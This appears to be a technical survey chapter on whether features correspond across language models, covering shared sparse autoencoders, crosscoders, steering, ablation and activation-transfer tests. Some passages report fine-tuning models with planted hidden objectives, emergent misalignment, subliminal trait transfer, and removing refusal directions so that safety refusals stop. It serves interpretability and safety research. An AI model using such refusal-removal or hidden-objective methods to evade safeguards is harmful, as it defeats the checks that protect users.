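| SharedSAE | The sum of normalised encoder outputs, or one model alone | No reserved place |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Both models for shared latents, one model for reserved ones | Reserved latents |
| Reference feature atlas | All the panel models together | A second dictionary for each new model |

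### How SharedSAE works

Each model m has its own encoder, which gives one activation for every latent in the shared dictionary:

a_m = ReLU(W_m(x_m − b_m) + c_m)

Under joint selection, the active latents are those with the k largest entries in

Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖

where the sum runs over the models. Ognev and colleagues call each term a vote. Dividing by the length ‖a_m‖ stops the model with the largest activations from deciding everything. Suppose there are two models, three latents and room for one active latent. The first model's activations are (4, 3, 0) and the second's are (0, 300, 400). The plain sum is (4, 303, 400), which selects the third latent, although it is inactive in the first model. The normalised votes are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), which selects the second latent, the only one active in both.

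Typical activation sizes in the four models differ by a factor of about 1,000. In a trial without normalisation, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote and two of the other models for almost none. The normalisation affects only which latents are selected, and they keep their original activations.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four models. This lets any model select its own latents after training without the others, which is called solo selection. In a short trial without these steps, Gemma's reconstruction score under solo selection was 0.155, compared with 0.727 when they were included.

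The last component, cross-reconstruction, requires each decoder to reconstruct its model's activations from that model's own latents and, after rescaling, from every other model's latents. Llama's decoder can reconstruct Llama's activations from Qwen's latents only if each latent carries similar information in both models. In another short trial, removing this part of the loss barely affected how well each model reconstructed itself, but the variance explained across models fell from 0.60 to 0.04. The median correlation between a latent's activations in different models also fell, from 0.87 to 0.70, so some of the agreement that SharedSAE reports results directly from training for it.

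### Reconstruction on four models

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on one late layer from each of four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 128 active per token. For comparison, they trained a dedicated autoencoder of the same size on each model and retrained the earlier shared designs on the same text.

They measured variance explained and loss recovered. Loss recovered is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions doesn't harm the model's predictions, and 0 if the reconstructions are no better than the average activation. The table shows averages over the four models, with solo selection where the design allows a choice.

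| Dictionary | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated autoencoders | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Standard crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

Sharing a dictionary reduces the variance SharedSAE explains only slightly, to 96.6% of what the dedicated autoencoders explain. SPARC and the crosscoder have low averages mostly because they explain only about a quarter of the variance for Gemma.

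Ognev and colleagues also replaced one model's activations with a reconstruction from another model's latents. This recovered 94% of the loss on average, so most of the information used at this layer to predict the next token can be read from another model's activations. That is strong evidence that the models' activation spaces are similar as a whole, but it doesn't show that individual latents correspond.

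### Why solo selection is the fairer test

Joint selection makes a latent active on the same tokens in every model, which alone can produce a high correlation between its activations. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, and on those tokens its activation in each model is drawn independently and uniformly between 1 and 2. The correlation over all tokens is still 0.96, because both activations are zero on the other 99%.

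Under solo selection, each model's encoder selects its 128 latents without information from the other models, so the models no longer agree automatically. Ognev and colleagues correlated each latent's activations between every pair of models. The table shows the median correlation over latents.

| Dictionary | Joint selection | Solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
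| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 |
| Dedicated autoencoders, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

SPARC has the highest score under joint selection but one of the lowest under solo selection, where its overall median correlation is zero. This is because the pairs without Gemma include thousands of rarely active latents whose activations don't correlate across the two models. Gemma's encoder selects only 7,719 of SPARC's latents, and in pairs that include Gemma, the median correlation is 0.74–0.77. About a quarter of SPARC's dictionary is therefore shared across the models.

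Other solo results for SharedSAE point the same way. On an average token, all four encoders selected 59 of the same latents out of 128, compared with about 3 by chance. Ognev and colleagues also computed the effective number of models that use each latent:

effective number = (Σ n_m)² / Σ n_m²

where n_m is the number of tokens on which model m selects the latent. If the counts are 300, 100, 100 and 100, the effective number is 3. If only one model ever selects the latent, it is 1. Two scores of this kind came out at 3.88 and 3.90 out of 4, which sounds like almost perfect sharing. However, shuffling the latents among others that each model uses about equally often still gave 3.65 and 3.43. The overlap on individual tokens is much better evidence.

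The solo correlation of 0.79 is slightly higher than the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues found between two separately trained dictionaries of Qwen3. But only the SharedSAE encoders were trained to agree, so this doesn't show that the four models agree as well as one model agrees with itself. All these dictionaries were trained on fewer than 4 million activation vectors, repeated many times. Ghosh and colleagues found that latents are still far from settled with so little data, so more text might raise the scores for separately trained dictionaries.

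A better baseline would be a second SharedSAE, trained with a different random seed, with its latents matched to those of the first. Three seeds gave nearly equal reconstruction scores, but this doesn't show that their latents match.

### Descriptions and effects on the output

To test whether latents mean the same thing in each model, Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate description of each latent from each model's strongest activations, then compared the four. For 88 of 90 latents, all four descriptions gave the same concept. However, these latents were not typical, because most came from a group chosen for broad use and high correlation between models. The test also partly repeats the activation test, because descriptions based on the same passages will usually agree.

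A second test used 100 latents from across the frequency range. Only about 17% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9 for clarity in any model. Those that did averaged 0.85 across all four models, so descriptions that were clear in one model were mostly clear in the others. Clarity scores for the same latent correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for whether changing the latent had the described effect correlated at only 0.37.

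Ognev and colleagues measured effects more directly by adding a latent's decoder direction to each model's activations and recording the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. For 280 latents, again mostly chosen for their agreement, the median overlap between models was 0.19, where 1 is perfect. Mismatched latents had an overlap of 0.00. Agreement is probably higher than 0.19 because different words can express the same concept. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

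They also steered text generation with 12 latents, at several multiples of each latent's strong natural activation. A panel of language models judged how often each latent's concept appeared and how coherent the text was.

| Dose | Rise in the share of texts with the concept | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16–0.22 | Almost unchanged |
| 2 | 0.30–0.42 | Clearly lower |
| 4 | About 0.5 | Text breaks down |

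Steering with random latents at matching strength changed the share by at most 0.04, so the effect depends on the direction. The response was similar in all four models, although Gemma's text was judged incoherent even without steering. Latents for geological layers and for text in capitals worked in every model, while latents for particular tokens, such as month names, never did.

The solo results support a one-to-one match by activation for most SharedSAE latents. Their effects are related but differ too much for exact identity. The decoder directions also agree only partly, with an SVCCA score of 0.34 for their arrangement, compared with 0.17 after shuffling the pairs.

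### Attaching a new model

Ognev and colleagues add a new model by training only an encoder and decoder for it. They freeze the shared dictionary, including the original models' encoders and decoders, and the latents keep their descriptions. The original models jointly select the active latents in half of the training steps, and the new model selects them in the other half.

They tested this by training the dictionary on three of the four models and then attaching the fourth. Under solo selection, the attached models explained about 98% as much variance as their dedicated autoencoders. Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four layers use a different kind of attention, reached 97%.

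Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of one of the original models, reached 100.6%. Its latents had a median correlation of 0.79 with those of the original models, the same as the four original models had with each other. This is encouraging for reusing descriptions after fine-tuning, but the test was fairly easy because the dictionary already included the base version, and the text was educational web pages, not conversations, where instruction tuning should matter most. The two Llama models also share coordinates, so researchers could compare their decoder directions for each latent to see which ones tuning had moved.

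If a new model is attached successfully, its activations contain the information needed to predict the shared latents, but an autoencoder trained on that model alone might not learn them.

### Whether training imposes the sharing

SharedSAE's training rewards shared latents, which could explain why it finds them. Solo selection only partly addresses this objection, because it removes the constraint at test time but not during training. Ognev and colleagues offer several other controls.

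- **New text.** On Wikipedia, which the dictionary had never seen, the median solo correlation was 0.72. The agreement therefore isn't limited to the training corpus.
- **No selection.** They took 66 latents that seemed to belong to one model and examined the raw encoder outputs. For 41 of them, other models responded to the same text after all, and only 24 were clearly exclusive.
- **Free pairing.** They predicted one model's latents from any combination of another model's latents. This explained 66–70% of the variance, compared with 69–74% when they used only the latent with the same number.
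- **Known concepts.** They created artificial activations for three models from 512 known concepts. A shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate dictionaries that were matched afterwards.

These controls make it unlikely that the agreement is only an artefact of joint selection, but they provide less evidence about what the models don't share. The 24 exclusive latents are 0.07% of the dictionary, but SharedSAE reserves no latents for exclusive features, and its training favours latents that serve all four models. Exclusive features could be missing from the dictionary, or be part of the variance it fails to explain. A useful further control would be to replace one model with a copy with random weights and measure how much "sharing" the method still finds.

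Because SharedSAE has a separate encoder for each model, it can also hide differences within a family that separate dictionaries would reveal. Suppose two models represent the same plane, but dictionaries trained on each model alone learn axes that differ by 45 degrees. Those dictionaries match only as a family. A shared dictionary can use one pair of axes and give each model an encoder and decoder that convert to it, so the latents match one to one. This match shows that one set of axes can describe both models, but not that those axes are privileged in either model.

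### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken look for differences between models instead of common features. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared latents, so their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 latents belong only to the first model, 5% only to the second, and the rest to both. The reserved latents have no decoder direction in the other model, so that model's reconstruction error can't influence them.

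These latents are exclusive by construction, just as SharedSAE's are shared by construction, so they need separate validation. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the new crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives.

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted an alignment map and used it to carry a latent's direction into the other model. They steered each model with its version of the direction, and a language model rated the latent's exclusivity from 1 (the effects are the same) to 5 (they are completely different). Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. However, a high score can also mean that the map is poor. The map is trained to minimise average error, so it may handle rare directions badly, and a rare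 feature that both models have could look exclusive.

The shared latents were tested with a sycophancy direction that another method had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This direction was translated into Qwen3-8B by averaging the Qwen directions of the shared latents closest to it. Steering Llama with the original direction and Qwen with the translated one had very similar effects. The original direction's cosine with its closest single latent was only 0.38, so the result is better evidence that a group of latents corresponds across the two models than that any one latent does.

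They then compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table lists the main reserved latents, which all had the maximum exclusivity score.

| Model | Latent | Steering up | Steering down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers on censored topics |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority | No clear effect |
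| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusals | Refuses even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Stops refusing, but mostly invents the requested text |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

The copyright latent is the most impressive result, because Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't know about this difference beforehand. The DeepSeek latent is a weaker replication because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, so its latent and Qwen's may be the same inherited feature. Comparing the two directly would test this.

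The method works best as a first screen. Most reserved latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The main Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four, but latents for narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that an exclusive latent suggests only that the other model has no linearly corresponding direction, and that model may still have the concept.

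### Reference atlases and what they leave over

Wu and Che want to audit new models without interpreting a dictionary from scratch each time. They train a dictionary of 65,536 latents, called the atlas, on four models and interpret it once. To attach a fifth model, they run the panel on some text, compute the atlas latents, and fit a linear decoder that predicts the new model's activations from them:

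residual = new model's activation − decoder × atlas latents

A second autoencoder, trained on the residual, looks for features that the panel doesn't cover.

In this design, the new model has no encoder, so it doesn't affect which latents are active. The attachment measures how well the panel's latents predict the new model's activations, which is evidence about whole-space similarity. Like a crosscoder, the atlas can't distinguish redistribution from novelty. If the new model uses one of the panel's features on different text, the difference goes into the residual and looks like a new feature.

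The residual is also large. When Wu and Che excluded Mistral-7B from the panel and attached it afterwards, the atlas left 59% of Mistral's variance unexplained. For Qwen2.5-7B, the unexplained share was 73% when it was attached afterwards and 53% when it was in the panel. Much of the residual probably consists of ordinary features that the atlas reconstructs badly.

To test the residual dictionary, Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the ancient theory of planetary epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on text that showed the objective than on control text. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds per model). On Mistral, the best relevant latent had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary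 autoencoder and 9 in a crosscoder.

The comparison gives the atlas an advantage. Wu and Che trained the residual dictionary on the same transcripts they used to rank its latents, and about half of those transcripts showed the planted behaviour. The other two methods used 400 million training tokens, so the transcripts can have made up only a tiny part of their training data. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same transcripts would show how much subtracting the atlas reconstruction helps.

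Suppressing the six strongest residual directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, and the behaviour remained absent from control answers. But the results would look the same if the suppression had made the model's answers generic, which Wu and Che warn such interventions can do.

Wu and Che also found a group of residual latents in the original Qwen model that related to emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing them reduced refusals on political prompts from 100% to 64%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. They present this as a finding about Qwen compared with four particular models, since a panel with more closely related models might have covered the same features.

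## Testing whether a matched feature plays the same role

A feature can match in direction and activation across two models and still play a different role in each, because fine-tuning can change the later layers that respond to it. Suppose adding one unit of the feature's direction leaves the logit for "Wait" unchanged in the base model but raises it by 2 in the fine-tune, making the word about seven times as likely relative to other words. Researchers therefore have to intervene in both models to compare the feature's roles.

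### Four tests and their controls

The table lists four tests from weakest to strongest. A and B are the two models, and M is an alignment map from A's space to B's.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Runs both models on the same inputs and compares when the features are active | The features respond to the same things |
| Addition | Adds each feature's direction to its own model, or A's mapped direction to B | The later layers respond to the directions in the same way |
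| Removal | Subtracts each feature's contribution while its model runs normally | Both models rely on the feature for the same thing |
| Substitution | Replaces B's feature with A's: a_B − h_B d_B + h_A M d_A | B can use A's feature in place of its own |

Passing a stronger test doesn't guarantee passing a weaker one. A direction can steer a model even if the model never produces it on ordinary text. Such a direction would pass the addition test but fail the activation test.

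The activation test needs a comparison with mismatched pairs and with related features, since a latent for refusals will correlate with almost anything that responds to violent text. For the addition test, the main danger is that any large enough push changes the output. Researchers therefore compare the direction with others of equal length:

- a random direction, to see whether any push of that size would do
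- an orthogonal direction, which has no component along the one under test
- a direction from the wrong layer, to see whether the effect depends on where it came from
- a direction from the wrong source, such as a random direction in A that goes through the same map, to see whether the map alone produces the effect

Removing a feature requires the same controls, plus a check that the model still writes sensible text. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) removed Gemma-2-27B's own refusal direction, and every response became repetitive. The model also stopped refusing, and a safety classifier flagged 91% of the responses as unsafe, so counting refusals alone would have made the removal look like it had worked without side effects.

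A substitution test should also include two controls. Putting B's own feature back in through the same code should change nothing, and inserting A's feature from a different input should make B perform worse.

### A direction that only one model acts on

The clearest case of a shared direction with different effects involves backtracking, when a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B.

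They had the reasoning model work through 300 problems, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran both models on these same texts and computed, for each model,

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation at similar positions in all the texts

The best results came from layer 10 and tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Taking activations from before the event makes it more likely that the vector contributes to the decision to backtrack rather than just recording it. Ward and colleagues added each vector to each model and counted how often the model wrote words such as "wait".

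| | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Vector from the reasoning model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors had similar effects on the reasoning model, and their cosine similarity was about 0.74. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.05.

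This pattern is hard to explain if fine-tuning either created the direction or left its effect unchanged. In the first case, the base model's activations would contain no usable version of the direction, and in the second, the base model would backtrack too. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but", so later layers of the reasoning model must convert it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation.

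The base model's vector had a stronger effect on the reasoning model than five other interventions: adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the activations, and adding directions for deductive steps or for setting up a problem. However, random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, so some of the vector's effect may come from a general tendency to backtrack when something disturbs the computation.

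The cosine of 0.74 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two models share coordinates and processed the same text, so the difference between almost any two sets of passages might point in a similar direction in both models. The cosine between the two models' "deduction" vectors would be a useful baseline. Since 0.74² is about 0.55, nearly half of each vector's squared length is orthogonal to the other vector.

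Counting "wait" is an imperfect measure of backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing the word as backtracking, but at the highest steering strength in the comparison it labelled only 48% that way. Ward and colleagues' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%, but some of the measured increase in backtracking probably comes from the model writing "wait" without backtracking.

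Nobody knows what the direction does in the base model, either. The experiment shows that it doesn't cause backtracking there, but it might make the model express more doubt without backtracking. The direction's effect differs between the models, but fully describing how its role changed would require knowing what it does in both.

The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is present in much of the text, and Ward and colleagues found cases where either the direction or backtracking occurred without the other. It would therefore make a poor detector of backtracking, although it passes the addition test in the reasoning model. They examined only one reasoning model and call the result an existence proof.

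Another account is that fine-tuning changes how the model moves between states, not how it responds to one direction. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) took one activation vector per sentence of reasoning and fitted a statistical model that switches between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for predicting the next vector. For the same Llama pair, the probability of staying in a state from one sentence to the next was 0.70 in the base model and 0.82 in the reasoning model. If these probabilities were constant, a state would last on average about three sentences in the base model and between five and six in the reasoning model.

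On this view, a push along the backtracking direction might work only in a model that can enter a lasting "reconsider" state. That is compatible with repurposing, because the later layers would still have to respond to an old direction in a new way. But Harrasse and colleagues' analysis doesn't single out the backtracking direction, so it can't show that this happens.

### Misalignment directions within and across families

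Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that different fine-tunes of one model can share a direction for this behaviour. They took a direction from one misaligned fine-tune of a Qwen2.5 model and used it to remove the behaviour from others with different training set-ups. This removal test needs no map between the models because the fine-tunes share coordinates.

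Syed tried the same across families. He fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and counted how many of their answers to 115 prompts contained unrequested code. For each model, he subtracted the average final-layer activation before fine-tuning from the average after it. He then mapped these directions from one model to another using ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights.

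A direction counted as causal if subtracting it reduced the number of answers with unwanted code by at least 2 without making the text incoherent. It counted as specific if every control direction of equal length produced less than half that reduction. The controls were a random direction, an orthogonal one, and one from the wrong layer or source.

| Direction | Reduction in answers with code | Controls passed |
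|---|---|---|
| Llama's own | 51 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen's own | 38 | 3 of 3 |
| Ministral's own | 38 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma's own | 21 | 2 or 3, depending on the random seed |
| Qwen to Llama | 46 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 43 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen to Ministral | 25 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemma to Llama | 23 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma to Ministral | 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Ministral to Llama | 13 | 0 of 3 |

The other six transfers reduced the count by 1 at most. So 6 of the 12 transfers were causal and none was specific. The threshold of 2 is too low to mean much, because generating the answers again changed the count by up to 11, but all six causal transfers reduced it by more than 11.

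Without the controls, the transfer from Qwen to Llama would look nearly as good as Llama's own direction. Syed concludes that the mapped directions act as a general disturbance. Vector length may explain part of this. Random controls with the length of Llama's own direction changed at most 2 answers, but at least one control with the length of the direction from Qwen removed 23 or more. The controls were random in both cases, so the mapped vector was probably longer, or Syed applied it more strongly. At a smaller size, the mapped direction might have had a specific effect or none.

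Syed's results within each model also resemble the backtracking case. Subtracting the direction from a fine-tuned model removed much of the behaviour, but adding it to the original model had little effect. In Llama, Gemma and Ministral, 4 of 115 answers contained code before the addition and 4 after it. In Qwen, the count rose from 4 to 14.

### How the map's training data limits transfer

Armstrong and colleagues obtained much better results with ridge regression, using 11 chat models from five families and 110 ordered pairs. They took each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, carried it into another model and added it while that model answered harmless requests. They report

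recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals without steering) / (refusals with the model's own direction − refusals without steering)

A similar ratio measures removal, using the drop in refusals of harmful requests.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery, addition | Recovery, removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| The same plus harmful and harmless instructions | 102% | 82% |
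| The same plus similar instructions from other data sets | 88% | 78% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | 4% |
| Control: random direction through the first map | 0% | 2% |

These transfers pass the test that Syed's transfers failed. Removal improved to 101% when Armstrong and colleagues fitted a separate map and direction for each layer.

They explain the differences between maps by coverage. Ridge regression learns little about directions along which its training activations barely vary. If the squared activations along some direction add up to s, the map keeps a share s/(s + λ) of that direction, or 90% when s is nine times λ and 10% when it is a ninth of λ. The coverage score c is the length that remains after this shrinkage, as a share of the original length. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if a linear relation holds between the models on the relevant inputs, the expected angle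 θ between the carried direction and the receiver's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, c was 0.88 with the map for ordinary questions and 0.995 after they added the instructions. In the best case, κ = 1, these scores limit the angle to 28 degrees and 6 degrees.

The 102% result shows that the difference between harmful and harmless instructions steers both models, but it adds little evidence that anything else about the feature corresponds. A map fitted to harmful and harmless instructions in both models will carry that difference from one model to the other almost by construction. The 54% from the map fitted to ordinary questions is more informative, because that map had to place refusal correctly without any such examples.

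Coverage may also explain part of Syed's failure. He seems to have fitted his maps on the same 115 prompts, far fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But he also used the final layer and a behaviour that fine-tuning had just added, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing the two studies.

Languages give a sharper example of uneven transfer. Chen and colleagues took vectors that steer Gemma-2-9B's output language and mapped them to Gemma-2-2B. For Bulgarian, the smaller model's own vector had an accuracy of 0.31, while the transferred vector had 0.01. For Czech, the figures were 0.42 and 0.02. Languages that are common in web text transferred better, as expected if the map had little Bulgarian or Czech to learn from.

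### Recognising a concept and changing it

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers towards it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They scaled the directions so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same KL divergence. This is a stricter control than equal length, because a model can be more sensitive in some directions than in others. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference between class averages.

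They then transferred probes and steering vectors between models, using the appropriate conversion for each. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Part of the gap between probe and steering transfer comes from the measure, because the original probes were almost perfect and their scores had little room to vary. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes still transferred better than the steering directions in nine of the twelve comparisons. The maps fitted text about the two concepts worse than neutral text, which could also have weakened the steering. The tendency is consistent, but a probe that works after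 transfer is at best moderate evidence that the steering direction will work too.

### The same trait with different side effects

Two directions can promote the same obvious outputs and differ in everything else they do. This matters in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that is unrelated to that trait. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for owls develops the same preference. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

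Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction that the student learns. To see why it rarely crosses between models, they found directions for ten animal preferences and emotions in a Qwen and an OLMo model. They steered each model with its own direction and measured how much this helped it predict text that one of the two models had written under the influence of the trait:

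relative loss reduction = (loss without steering − loss with steering) / loss without steering

Each model's directions helped most reliably with its own text. OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text about the traits. But in two models from the OLMo family, the directions helped in every combination.

The result from Blank and colleagues shows that the outcome of an addition test depends on which outputs the researcher checks. A direction for liking owls can raise the probability of "owl" in both models but shift their number lists in unrelated ways. Because Blank and colleagues didn't transfer any direction between models, their result isn't evidence about alignment maps.

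### Steering vectors from language to vision

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, check these side effects directly, and extend the comparison to models that process images. They start from what they call a word's J-lens vector,

v = Jᵀu

where u is the vector that the model uses to score the word at the output, and J is the matrix of derivatives from a chosen layer to the last one, averaged over many texts. To first order, v is the direction that most increases the word's score. They then fit a Procrustes rotation from one model's word vectors to another's, and test it on words that they left out of the fit.

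For language models from different families, they fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and steered with 300 others. They then compared the effects of the rotated vector and the receiver's own vector on about 2,500 further words. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.78 at middle depth, compared with 0.85 for the best unrestricted linear map and about zero when they shuffled the word pairs. The side effects therefore correspond fairly well, at least for single words.

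They next rotated vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Adding "elephant" minus "dog" to the network's representation of the image made the model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. They also changed the representation of only one half of a picture with two dogs. The model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% when they used Qwen3-VL-2B's own vector and 0% when they used a shuffled rotation.

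Two of their controls limit what this shows. On a blank image, the same vectors still made the model name the new object in 32% of tests, so part of the effect is a push towards the answer regardless of the picture. For whole pictures, rotating GloVe vectors, which come only from counts of which words occur together, succeeded in 51% of tests. The J-lens vectors succeeded in 87%, and a version with as few dimensions as GloVe in 74%. Much of the correspondence could therefore come from ordinary similarity between words.

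Because Qwen3-VL also learned from text, Murphy and Brostow tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text, and the transfer was much weaker. A rotated vector raised the score of the intended class by 3.1 on a log scale, compared with 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. Scores for closely related classes rose about two-thirds as much. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The broad group transfers much more than the individual class, which fits family-level correspondence better than exact identity.

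Murphy and Brostow also define the J-lens vectors by their effect on an output word, so a match between these vectors does not show whether they would pass the activation test.

### Replacing one model's activations with another's

Substituting mapped activations into another model is a harder test of the map. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026), a linear map predicted the direction of Pythia-410M's activations from those of Pythia-160M with an average cosine of about 0.97. Zhang and Xin gave both models 396 multi-step reasoning questions, then inserted the smaller model's mapped activations into one layer of the larger model.

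| What the larger model received | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| No insertion | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Text written by the smaller model | 8.3% |
| A small amount of the mapped activations, added | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations as a replacement | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from a different question, as a replacement | 0.6% |
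| Random vectors of the normal length, as a replacement | 0.0% |

Reinserting the larger model's own activations had no effect, so the code worked. Replacing them with the mapped vectors destroyed performance. The mapped vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the larger model's own, but correcting the length hardly helped. Even after the correction, mapped vectors from the right question worked little better than those from a different question.

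The addition result is less informative. Its gain of 0.4 percentage points is within the range of chance, but the larger model had little room to improve, since it already had the whole question, and giving it text from the smaller model didn't help either. The addition was also tiny. If Zhang and Xin multiplied the short mapped vectors by their stated factor of 0.01 without lengthening them first, they changed the activations by only about 0.01%.

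Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with a nonlinear map. For three pairs of models, the mapped activation was closest to the correct question's activation, out of 20, in 45–50% of cases. He then replaced the activation at the last token of a neutral prompt with the mapped one and checked whether the generated text resembled the original question. It did in 7 of 30 trials (23%) for Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, compared with none when he inserted the activation for a different question. It never did in the two transfers into Mistral-7B. The positive result is fragile because there were only seven successes and the 30 trials repeat only ten questions.

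### Why steering tolerates a poor match

Steering changes the receiving model's activation along one direction and leaves most of it alone. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the model's own direction, and the direction carried over from the other model has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Steering with the carried direction then has half the effect, and doubling the strength makes up the difference. If the component perpendicular to the model's own direction does little harm, an error of 60 degrees is barely noticeable. The strength therefore has to be fixed in advance, or set by the side effects, before anyone compares two directions.

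Replacing a whole activation discards the original, so the map must preserve every feature that the later layers use. Even with the length corrected, a cosine similarity of 0.97 leaves an error about 23% as long as the activation. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, adding the refusal direction at 10–80% of the typical activation length made models refuse harmless requests. Most directions have weaker effects, but an error of this size at every token of a question could easily disrupt reasoning.

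Substitution between models can work. Chen and colleagues' stitched GPT-2 models predicted text about as well as the smaller model alone, and Ognev and colleagues recovered most of the loss when they rebuilt one model's activations from another's latents. Both tested next-token prediction on ordinary text, which is probably an easier test than questions that need several correct steps.

These experiments replaced everything at a layer, so their failures don't show which features failed to correspond, and their successes don't show that any particular one did. A test of a single feature would swap only that feature's component. Blank and colleagues did this between a student and the model it started from, which share coordinates:

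new activation = a_student − (a_student · v)v + (a_original · v)v

Here v is the direction the student learned, scaled to length one. The swap removed more than half of the student's new preference and left the rest of its activation unchanged. The same swap between separately trained models would need an alignment map, but only for one direction at a time.

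## Judging a claim of family-level correspondence

Showing that two models share a family of features requires several kinds of evidence, and strong evidence of one kind can't make up for a lack of another. The table lists the evidence each claim needs.

| Evidence | Family-level correspondence | Redistribution | Exact identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group is stable in its own model | Needed | Needed | Needed |
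| Researchers fix the group before they examine the target model | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The match holds on held-out inputs, above chance and above nearby controls | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Relations among the members carry over | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Individual members' directions, activations and causal effects | No requirement | A measured change in at least one, beyond the same-model baseline | One-to-one agreement in all three, at the level of the same-model baseline |

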